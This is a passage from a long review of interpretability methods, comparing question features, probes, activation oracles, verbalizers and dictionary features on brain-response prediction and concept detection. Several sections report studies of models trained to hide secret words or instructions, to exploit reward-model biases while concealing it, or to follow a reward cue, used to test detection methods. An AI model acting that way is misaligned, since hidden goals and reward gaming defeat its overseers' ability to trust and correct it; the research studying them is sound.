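QA-Emb and the methods that followed it answer questions by reading the text. The studied model isn't used, so swapping it for another would leave every entry in the vector unchanged. To learn about the studied model, researchers have to get the answers from its activations. They can train a separate probe for each question, or train a language model to take activations as input and answer in words. A probe is simple enough to check thoroughly, whereas a language model trained this way can take any question but has more ways to reach the right answer without using the activations.

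### A probe for each question

Suppose we want to know whether one layer of a studied model encodes the answer to "Does the text mention time?" We put the question to an answering model for a few thousand texts, pass the same texts through the studied model, and record an activation x for each. Then we look for weights w and a constant b such that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 when the answer is yes and close to 0 when it is no. The accuracy on new texts measures the question's decodability. The weights also give the question a direction in the studied model's activations, which researchers can then use in interventions.

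Accuracy on the training texts means very little, because a linear probe on activations of 1,024 numbers can almost always fit any set of answers to 1,025 texts, including random ones. A probe can also score well on new texts by luck. If a researcher tries 80 layers, tests each probe on 100 texts with evenly split answers, and reports the best layer, that layer will score about 62 per cent by chance, assuming the layers' results are independent. One control is to shuffle the answers among the texts and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

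Another control is a text-only baseline, such as a linear classifier that receives only a count of each word. Words like "yesterday" reveal the answer to the question about time. If the baseline reaches 93 per cent accuracy and the probe 94, the activations may encode little more than the words themselves, which even a random network preserves. Questions that require facts not stated in the text are a better test of what the studied model has learned. One example is whether the city in a text is a capital, which a small studied model may not have learned even if the answering model has. If a probe answers correctly for cities absent from its training texts, and the word-count baseline does not, the information probably came from the studied model.

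The small networks that Sun and colleagues trained to answer their questions are already probes of this kind, because the embedding model behind them, AnglE, stays frozen. Their 96 per cent accuracy therefore measures how well the answers can be decoded from AnglE's embeddings. But the networks are not linear, so they may compute part of each answer themselves, and the 96 per cent is an average that doesn't show which questions they answered poorly. To study another model, a researcher could replace AnglE's embeddings with that model's activations. The answers depend only on the texts, so the same ten million or so answers could be reused for every layer of every model.

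To make the distilled model in QA-Emb, Benara and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa itself instead of fitting probes to its activations, so training could change those activations to encode the answers. The distilled model's 88.5 per cent agreement with Llama shows what RoBERTa can learn to compute, which may differ from what it encoded before fine-tuning.

### What a failed probe can mean

In the earlier example, the model's activations contain 3u₁ if the text mentions time and 2u₂ if it contains dialogue. Suppose the question is whether the text has exactly one of these features. In coordinates along u₁ and u₂, the answer is yes at (3, 0) and (0, 2), and no at (0, 0) and (3, 2). No straight line separates the yes cases from the no cases. The best linear probe gets three of the four right, or 75 per cent if the cases are equally common, while a small nonlinear network gets all four. It is debatable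 whether the model encodes the answer, because it encodes both features but the nonlinear probe combines them.

A linear probe can therefore fail even though the information is there. It can also fail because the researcher looked at the wrong layer or token, had too few examples, or trained on unreliable answers. The choice of layer mattered in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to separate rhetorical questions from genuine requests for information. Its simplest probe had an AUROC (the chance that a random rhetorical question scores higher than a random genuine one) of 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers and about 0.8 in deeper ones. A researcher who tried only an early layer might have concluded that the model barely represents the difference.

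### Similar accuracy, different rankings

A successful probe can also mislead. Yao and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B with two sets of human-labelled questions, 4,997 from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. Trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter set and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit set. Probes trained on one set and tested on the other still scored between 0.7 and 0.8. These scores look like good evidence of a single direction for "rhetorical question".

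They then ranked the same texts with both probes and compared the top fifth of each ranking. The overlap, which is the number of texts in both lists divided by the number in at least one, was often below 0.2. For the 484 Reddit test texts, an overlap below 0.2 means that two lists of 97 shared fewer than about 33 texts, while random lists would share about 19. The probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.4.

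The highest-ranked texts suggest why. The direction from Reddit ranked long arguments highest, ones in which each rhetorical question opens a new step. The direction from Twitter ranked short, punchy questions highest, and the Reddit text it ranked second was a genuine request for information about a dispute over visitation rights. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the Reddit probe had only 384 training examples. Comparing two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would show how much. But given how the texts differ, the probes probably learned partly different things.

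A written question fixes the meaning of its answer, but the direction found for it in the activations depends on the texts used for training. This is awkward for question features, whose dimensions seem to have meanings fixed in advance. Anyone who finds a direction for a question should at least repeat the process on a second collection of texts and compare the rankings as well as the accuracy.

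### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced *LatentQA*, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in ordinary language. In their training data, an assistant is given an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A second language model, the *decoder*, receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", whose correct answer comes from the instruction.

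Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the studied model. Its prompt contains the question and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the studied activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h has length 20 and v has length 300, v is first scaled down to length 20, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its original length.

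The training set of about a million examples combined Pan and colleagues' questions with yes/no questions from seven existing classification datasets. It also included a task that needs no annotation, predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. With the total held at 400,000 examples, Karvonen and colleagues found that including the prediction task improved most results.

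The oracles were tested on models that withheld information. Some versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models followed a coded instruction that they would not reveal, and for these the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. Across three tests of this kind, the oracles beat every earlier method that used the models' internals, but the best methods that used only prompts did better than the oracles on one test.

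### Where the oracle's answer comes from

A correct answer may reflect something the studied model computed. But the oracle may instead have recovered the input text from the activations and answered by reading it, a problem known as *text inversion*. The answer then comes from the oracle's own reading of the text, as it would if the oracle had been given the text directly. Training an oracle to predict the preceding tokens improves it, but also teaches it to recover text, which makes its answers harder to interpret. The oracle may also guess from the wording of the question and what it already knows.

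Asking about facts that appear neither in the text nor in the oracle's training can rule out both alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues adapted such a test from Li and colleagues, who had found that earlier decoders did hardly better than chance. They invented 100 people, each with a favorite food, a favorite sport and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the studied models on biographies of them. The oracles had trained only on the original models. They received activations from the prompt "My name is", followed by a name, and had to say what the person liked.

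For the three open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with the full oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 per cent. So the oracles can sometimes read these facts, which are not in the text, but they usually fail. The facts may have been hard to find, because the fine-tuned models were near chance on yes/no questions about them, even though they answered open questions with over 80 per cent accuracy.

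*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) addresses text inversion in the training data. A language model splits a studied model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the studied model's activations on it. Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with these raised the score on AObench, a new set of tests where guessing scores zero, from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading five neighbouring layers at once, along with some smaller changes, raised it to 0.435.

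Their tests also show that accuracy alone can misrepresent an oracle. On the task of detecting sycophancy from a model's reasoning, the original oracle nearly always answered no, and its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. A question feature that recorded only the oracle's yes or no would have lost nearly all of this information.

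In another test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activation of the last token and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored when it answered the same question from the full text. Beating this version of the text-only baseline is good evidence that the activations contributed. However, Bauer and colleagues note that in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

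For a fixed list of questions, probes still seem the better choice. When Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on particular tasks, the oracles never did better than simple linear probes. Oracles are more useful for open questions without prepared training data, but their answers to these questions often contain made-up details. Checking whether several sampled answers agree helps. On the secret-word task, 46.6 per cent of single answers were correct. Among cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 per cent were correct, but these made up only 19.4 per cent of all cases. An error that the oracle makes every time would still pass this check. A useful further check would be to ask the same question about the activations of an unrelated text, because an answer that stays the same did not come from the activations.

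### Descriptions without a question

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no question. A language model called the *activation verbalizer* turns one activation into a few short paragraphs of text. A second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the studied model and first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

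This is an autoencoder like those in dictionary learning, but with a paragraph of text in place of a list of feature values, and the same coverage formula applies. Coverage rose from 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

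High coverage does not rule out text inversion. The reconstructor is a copy of the studied model's earlier layers, so it could recompute the activation from a description that repeated the input word for word. The verbalizer can't copy a whole input, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the inputs were longer, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions contained many false statements about the input. Given a text on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use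 for checking individual statements.

A more persuasive case comes from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the most obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English with replies that had not, and they later found such data. An oracle could have answered a question about Russian, but someone would first have had to think of asking it. A yes would also have been weaker evidence, because the question would have suggested the answer.

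Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description causally. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than when they added a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description probably captured something the model used. However, the setting was fragile, and the original behavior did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

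The decoder's own knowledge is harder to exclude as a source of its descriptions. In another experiment, the studied model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had also learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. The verbalizer's training texts did not include the documents, but it started as a copy of the studied model, so it could have supplied the name from memory. But verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases and not reward models. If the references came only from memory, the layer should have mattered less.

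Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned verbalizers into oracles by training them on Pan and colleagues' questions. Rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Oracles that had been trained only to reproduce preceding tokens before they were trained on the questions were often about as good, and took less compute to make. Verbalizers also take a lot of compute to run. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens of output.

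### Describing dictionary features

A decoder can also take a dictionary feature's direction as input and label the feature without seeing the texts that activate it. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature descriptions to their oracles' training, but the results were too mixed to justify the added complexity.

He and colleagues tested activation oracles alongside their trained explainer. Texts written from the oracles' labels activated the feature 10 to 31 per cent of the time. In all six layers, this was less often than texts written from Neuronpedia's default labels. The oracles' labels predicted the feature's effect on the model's output about as well as the default ones. This makes sense for labels based on the feature's direction alone, because the direction is what the feature adds to the activation, while the encoder's weights determine which inputs activate the feature.

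In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a collaboration with Anthropic to make verbalizers available on Neuronpedia. These verbalizers were trained on whole activations, but they can often describe a single dictionary direction coherently too. Because a single direction is an unusual input, a fluent description may depend heavily on what the verbalizer tends to write. But a description of a direction is easier to test than one of a whole activation, because a researcher can write texts that fit the description and check whether the feature activates.

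Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why inspecting activations directly has become more urgent for Anthropic. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without written reasoning. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which he considers a natural question for interpretability research.

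## Which predicts brain responses to language better?

Researchers rarely test question features and dictionary features in the same way, but they have used both to predict the same people's brain responses to the same sentences, with the same regression method.

Most of these recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of brain tissue called *voxels*. A person listens to stories or sentences in the scanner. Researchers turn the text into a list of features, fit a weight for every feature in every voxel, and use the weights to predict responses to text they didn't use for fitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels.

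A high score means the features capture properties of text that the brain responds to, but it doesn't show that a language model encodes those properties. A feature that matters a great deal to a language model may also score nothing here because the brain doesn't respond to it. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (2026) describes a method that sorts features into those shared by brains and language models, those specific to brains, and those specific to models. The results below therefore show how useful the two kinds of feature are to a neuroscientist, and are only indirect evidence of what any model encodes.

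### What a list of questions can predict

Benara and colleagues used brain recordings of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. Predictions based on the answers to all 674 questions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the recorded responses to two held-out stories. This was 26 per cent higher than the score of Eng1000, the older set of 985 word-based features, and 5 per cent higher than that of activations from BERT, an early language model. It was 7 per cent lower than the score of the best LLaMA model.

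In a single voxel, a correlation of 0.116 would account for just over 1 per cent of the variance. But 0.116 is an average over about 100,000 voxels per person, many of which have little to do with language, and fMRI signals are noisy.

The size of the lead over Eng1000 also depends on how many time-shifted copies of each feature the regression received. It received 4, 8 or 12, because blood oxygen changes several seconds after a word. The 26 per cent lead matches Eng1000's average score of 0.092 with 8 copies. When the number of copies could differ between listeners, Eng1000 scored 0.097, which would reduce the lead to about 20 per cent.

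The pruned list of 29 questions scored 0.122 against 0.118 for Eng1000, a smaller lead than the full list had. Benara and colleagues plotted this result for only one of the three listeners. The full list scored about 0.14 for the same person, so pruning lowered the score by more than a tenth. That loss is reasonable for a model that someone can read in a minute, but it matters for later comparisons that used only the short list.

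### Thirty-five questions against a language model

Much of the same group made a stronger claim in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), which treats each question as a small theory about the brain. For example, the theory that some areas respond to language about time becomes "Does the input mention time?" They started with 606 questions and kept the 35 that a selection procedure found most reliably useful. These scored 0.097 on the original three listeners, 13.9 per cent above Eng1000. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable, because Eng1000 scored only about 0.085 in this one.

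They then added five listeners who had played no part in choosing the questions. Across all eight people, the model based on the 35 questions scored 12.0 per cent higher than the one based on LLaMA's activations. When they trained both models on only five stories, about 75 minutes of listening, the lead grew to 43 per cent.

The 674 questions had predicted brain responses worse than LLaMA, but the 35 questions predicted them better. A plausible reason is that a model with fewer features has fewer weights to fit and so picks up less noise. This would also explain why the lead grew when there was less training data. If so, the advantage would come from having few features, not from using questions as features.

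Singh and colleagues also checked whether the weights mean what the questions suggest. For 27 of the 35 questions, they found a roughly matching keyword in Neurosynth, a database that combines results from many earlier brain-imaging papers. The map of weights correlated positively with the database's map for 26 of the 27, and the average correlation was 0.17. They also wrote new stories in which each paragraph emphasised one question, and played them to one of the listeners. In the 1 per cent of voxels that the model predicted best, the new responses correlated with the old weights at 0.43 on average, although only 8 of the 35 correlations were individually significant. These checks are better evidence for the interpretation than the prediction score, because a question could improve predictions even if its map didn't resemble anything known.

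### Nastase's objections

In his *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues* (April 2026), Samuel Nastase, the referee who raised the rotation argument, liked the work and said he generally believed the results. He would accept the claim that the 35 questions perform on par with a language model and are easier to interpret, but he doubts that they perform better or that they perform well because they are interpretable.

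Several choices may have favored the short list. LLaMA received only the last ten words of the story, to match the input for the questions. Singh and colleagues considered this fair, but it removes context that a language model could use. Benara and colleagues had used the same limit when LLaMA came out ahead, so the limit alone can't explain the reversal, though it may well affect the size of the gap.

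Another choice was to compress each person's roughly 100,000 voxels into 100 components before fitting the models. Each component is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and the final predictions have to be mixtures of those 100 patterns. Nastase asks how much of the original variation they retain, and suspects that simplifying the target favors a simple model. The results for individual listeners give this some support. LLaMA did clearly better than the questions for one of the original three listeners, and the questions did better for the other two. For one of those two, the questions' advantage disappeared in an analysis of all voxels instead of the 100 components.

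Another problem with the 43 per cent lead is that the short list of questions benefited from far more data than LLaMA's activations did. Singh and colleagues chose the 35 questions using the full training set, about 20 hours per person, and only then fitted the weights on 75 minutes. The absolute gain is also small; Nastase reads the two scores off the chart as roughly 0.015 and 0.025.

As a simple control, he proposes cutting LLaMA's activations to 35 dimensions with the same kind of selection and repeating the comparison. If the reduced activations did as well as the questions on little data, the number of dimensions would explain the result. Without that control, the questions' lead over LLaMA is weak evidence that they better describe what the brain responds to.

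More broadly, he doubts how much the maps explain. An experimenter can conveniently ask whether a passage describes a journey, and some voxels will respond more when it does. But this doesn't tell us why they respond or what they compute, and the brain may not divide language up in this way. He points out that visual areas had positive weights for questions about texture and introspection, although the participants only listened to the stories. Singh and colleagues partly answer this doubt by showing that some of the maps predict responses to new stories, but this can't show that "journey" is a category the brain itself uses.

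### Electrodes on the brain

Singh and colleagues also tested the 35 questions on recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain, which track activity much faster than fMRI. Nine people, with 1,268 electrodes between them, had listened to the same 30-minute podcast. A language model answered each question for the current word, the last 1.5 seconds and the last 3 seconds, which gave 105 features. The researchers added *spectral* features, which describe the sound itself.

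In the 166 electrodes they selected for the comparison, the combined model predicted responses about as well as the activations of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, at many of the time lags they tried. The introduction to their paper and Microsoft's project page, which predates the review, both make the stronger claim that the questions outperformed the best language-model features on both kinds of recording.

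Nastase objects that much of the predictive performance comes from the sound features. On the electrodes, the questions alone were among the weakest models, about level with grammatical features and simple word embeddings. He also disagrees that electrodes mainly pick up sound, since LLaMA and GPT-2 activations predicted the electrode responses better than the sound features did. On this evidence, the case for the 35 questions rests on the fMRI results. Singh and colleagues do not appear to have publicly replied to the review.

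### Dictionary features on 200 sentences

In June 2026, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute published the most direct comparison with dictionary features, *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. They used high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people who had listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each. After passing the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B, they split the layer 12 activations into 32,000 features with a Matryoshka autoencoder, whose nested groups of features run from general to specific. They averaged each feature over a sentence's tokens to get its value for that sentence.

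They added one more number, the sentence's average *surprisal*, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability. Surprisal is a standard measure of how difficult a sentence is to process.

For each voxel, the procedure kept the 8,000 features with the strongest individual relation to its responses. A regression that sets most weights to zero then reduced these to a short list, and a ridge regression fitted the final weights. In an analysis of voxels chosen for their known response patterns, the list contained 18 features on average. These features and surprisal together predicted the responses about as well as Gemma's full activations did.

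Lepori and colleagues then ran three older sets of features through the same procedure, on voxels in the brain's language regions. These were Eng1000, the 29 questions from QA-Emb, and a set of 1,000 sparse word features. Their own model predicted the responses better than any of the three. They plotted the comparison without giving the scores, so the size of the difference is hard to state precisely.

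### Was the contest fair?

The questions were at an important disadvantage because Benara and colleagues had selected the 29 for ten-word snippets of podcast stories, while the dictionary features were selected separately for each voxel from its responses to these sentences. Three of the 29 questions concern dialogue, which may be uninformative for isolated sentences. The short list had also done worse than the full one on the stories it was made for. A fairer comparison would have used the procedure to select from all 674 questions, or from new ones written for these sentences.

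A large pool of candidates also has a disadvantage, because some features can match the training responses by chance. Each round of fitting used about 160 sentences, so even if all 8,000 candidates were noise, the best of them would correlate with a voxel's training responses at about 0.3. Features chosen this way would then fail on the held-out sentences, which are the only ones used for the final score. The pool was also smaller than the total of 32,000 features suggests, because only about 11,000 of them were active on at least one of the 200 sentences.

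The models that answered the questions matter less than one might expect. Lepori and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, as Benara and colleagues had. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would make fewer mistakes. In the original study, averaging several sets of answers raised the score from 0.105 with Mistral alone to 0.116, so better answers could plausibly raise it further. But the dictionary features came from Gemma 2 2B, which is about as old and much smaller, so a newer model might improve them too.

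Surprisal is a more serious concern because Lepori and colleagues always included it in the final regression for their own model. They describe the procedure for the older feature sets as the same, but do not say whether it included surprisal. Including it could make a large difference. In voxels that respond strongly to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal combined with dictionary features, and in one frontal language region the features brought no significant improvement. None of the 29 questions is about how predictable a sentence is, and the closest is about whether it is grammatically complex. If the questions were tested without surprisal, part of the dictionary's lead comes from surprisal, which neither method produces. Adding surprisal to the 29 questions and repeating the test would settle this with little extra work.

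### A near tie on stories

A second comparison, published a month earlier, found almost no difference. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used story recordings from the same public collection as Benara and colleagues, which if anything favored the questions. They trained a dictionary of about 16,000 features on a middle layer of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 sorted the features into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two graduate students checked a sample.

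The roughly 6,700 semantic features reached an average correlation of 0.285, against 0.278 for QA-Emb. Guo and colleagues call the two comparable, which seems right for a gap of 0.007. The whole dictionary, including features for grammar and individual words, reached 0.304, about 9 per cent above QA-Emb. All these scores are much higher than the 0.116 in the original QA-Emb study. This isn't evidence of better features, because Guo and colleagues looked only at about 5,000 voxels per person in the language regions, where any reasonable model does better than in the brain as a whole.

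Like Singh and colleagues, they checked their maps against earlier neuroscience. They used three earlier research programs to predict which of five brain regions would respond to which of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location, and marked 10 of the 25 combinations as likely. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of those were among the 10 marked as likely, compared with about three expected by chance. Both kinds of feature can therefore produce maps that agree with what neuroscientists already believed.

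The two comparisons slightly favor dictionary features. Their clearer advantage was on isolated sentences, but there they were compared with a question list that was written for another purpose and may have been used without surprisal. On stories, the setting most favorable to the questions, thousands of semantic dictionary features predicted brain responses about as well as the questions did.

### Why broad features go a long way

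The dictionary results help explain why the two are so close. Lepori and colleagues found that the 128 most general features in their dictionary predicted the language regions better than the other 30,000 or so combined. Many of the features their procedure chose most often also closely match one of the 29 questions. For example, the dictionary has features for descriptions of places, emotions and relationships, and technical vocabulary, while Benara and colleagues' list has questions about physical settings, relationships between people, and technical terminology. An unsupervised search through activations therefore produced much the same broad properties as a language model's list of what might matter to the brain.

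This may reflect the limits of fMRI as much as how the brain works. Lepori and colleagues note that a voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so narrow responses could cancel out. If so, the specific features that make up most of a large dictionary can hardly improve predictions of fMRI responses, and a tie on this test is weak evidence about their value elsewhere.

Some of the useful dictionary features would never have appeared on a list of questions. Two of the most frequently chosen ones are active on the first token of every sentence. If such a feature always has the value 60 there and 0 elsewhere, its average is 10 for a sentence of six tokens and 5 for a sentence of twelve. The sentences all had the same number of words, so a higher token count means that the model split rare words into pieces. The feature's average therefore tracks how unusual the vocabulary is, but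 only because the researchers averaged over tokens. Readers could not learn this from the feature's label on a website, which is based on the texts that activate it.

The short list of features selected for each voxel also varies with the sentences used. When Lepori and colleagues split the sentences in half and repeated the selection on each half, the average overlap between the two lists for the same voxel was only about 0.2 (the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list). The features chosen most often across all voxels were much more consistent. A claim that voxels of a certain kind respond to scenery is therefore safer than a claim about the 18 features selected for one voxel.

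Electrodes would be a harder test for both methods, since they pick up faster and more local activity than fMRI. In *Back to the Feature*, Kleinman and Goldstein (2026) applied dictionary features to electrode recordings of people listening to a story. When analyzed with the dimensions of ordinary activations, different brain regions had seemed to respond to much the same things. Dictionary features linked different regions to distinct sets of features, and Kleinman and Goldstein attribute the earlier uniformity to dimensions that mix several meanings. The 35 questions did poorly on electrodes unless sound features were added, so an electrode comparison might show a clearer difference between the two methods than fMRI has.

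## Which detects a concept better when it is known in advance?

Detection is a simpler test than predicting brain responses, because each text has a known right answer. Given a concept, such as "mentions a living room", each method scores every text for how likely it is to contain that concept. The usual measure is again AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

To detect a concept with a question feature, a user needs little more than the concept's name. An answering model can read each text and answer "Does the text mention a living room?", or a probe trained on some of those answers can predict the rest from activations. With a dictionary, the user must first find a matching feature among tens of thousands, and much of the dictionary's difficulty in detecting known concepts comes from this search. The user can search the feature labels or look for the feature that best separates texts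 already marked yes from those marked no.

### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of search on 500 concepts, using activations from two sizes of Gemma 2. For each concept, the positive examples were replies to ordinary instructions in which GPT-4o-mini had included the concept, and the negative examples were replies without it. The test set also had harder negatives, which used a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, one might mention a bank that lends money.

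The trained methods received 144 examples per concept, half of them positive. One of these methods, *difference in means*, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and scores a new text by how far its activations point in the resulting direction.

| Method | Uses the 144 examples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 |
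| Language model asked directly | no | 0.929 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the examples | yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | yes | 0.914 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | no | 0.695 |

The two dictionary rows use the same autoencoders and differ only in which feature is chosen. Choosing it with labelled examples closes 0.222 of the 0.245 gap to the linear probe, so most of the gap comes from relying on the feature's label to choose it.

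The low score is more striking because the test should have favoured the dictionaries. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for these same dictionaries and tested each concept using the feature with that label. They acknowledge that the labels partly explain the low score, since automatic labelling tends to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

The small differences at the top of the table are less informative. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a trained method could score well partly by recognising the writer. A baseline that used only word counts reached 0.914, and Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical quirks of generated text. The language model asked directly had no examples to learn these quirks from. It also rated texts on a coarse scale from 0 to 2, which produces ties that AUROC counts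 as half right. Its slightly lower score is therefore weak evidence that probes detect concepts better than direct questions do.

Dictionary features chosen by label still did poorly when concepts were rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples per concept, which left about 1 per cent of the texts positive, and the order of the methods hardly changed. Rarity could have favoured dictionary features, since each is inactive on most text.

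### More than a hundred classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no tasks, most from existing datasets, such as judging whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. To build the dictionary probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, that used the activation itself.

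To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation examples to choose the best method for each task, once with dictionary probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when dictionary probes were excluded. The probes that scored best on the validation examples did not always score best on new ones.

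They expected dictionaries to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe that starts from ready-made concepts has less to learn. They trained probes on as few as two examples, varied the share of yes answers from 5 to 95 per cent, and mislabelled up to half of the training examples. On average, dictionary probes were not meaningfully better in any of these conditions.

They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label described mentions of living rooms but did not indicate this limit. Across eight tests with changed texts, ordinary logistic regression generally did better.

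Labels also made some good features hard to find. The best single feature for recognising things in Italy scored 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so nobody searching the labels for Italy would have found it.

The clearest success for a single feature came from a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences on which it differed from the labels were in fact ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority verdict differed from the label on 25 per cent of them. On those sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, and logistic regression had also identified many of the wrong labels.

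An earlier Anthropic report had found dictionary probes slightly better than ordinary ones on one dataset. It used each feature's highest value over the whole text, which gives a probe more information than the last token alone. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the dictionary probes' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the competing methods still used only the last token, and when they were given a comparable way to use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this difference in access to the text cannot explain every disagreement in the literature. Explaining them all would require comparisons with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

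### One concept in different forms

Some concepts take different forms in different datasets. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied *answerability*, whether someone can answer a question from the information available. In one dataset, a passage may or may not contain the answer. In another, a list of equations may leave out a variable needed for the last equation. In a third, the question is about the age of a person who may or may not be a known celebrity.

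They searched a dictionary of 131,000 features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard set of passages and questions. On new SQuAD examples, the best features were right about 80 per cent of the time and linear probes about 90 per cent. Neither was reliable on other datasets. Several features and the probes did well on the equations. A few features matched the probes on another set of passages and questions, and some did fairly well on celebrities, where the probes did badly. The features did poorly on a set of yes/no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but was no better than using the best single feature on the other datasets.

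The dictionary did contain good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, even in an earlier layer where the overall results were worse. These were different from the features the SQuAD search had found. A user would need labelled examples of each kind to find them, and could also use those examples to train a probe.

Heindrich and colleagues did not test asking a language model the question directly. The question would be worded the same way for every dataset, but a better-informed model might know a celebrity's age when Gemma does not.

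### Do dictionaries lose the information?

According to Peng and colleagues, the results from Wu's and Kantamneni's groups led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. They think this pessimism is too broad. In both groups' studies, the concept is an input, which someone names and the method must act on. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are best suited to tasks in which the concept is the output, such as finding which properties of headlines predict clicks. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer, even if it is a familiar idea such as surprise.

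They also explain why dictionaries do worse with known concepts. A reconstruction, they say, holds strictly less information than the original activation, so it offers less with which to detect anything. Part of this is a theorem. If Y is the answer to a question, x the activation, and z the feature values computed from x, then

I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; x)

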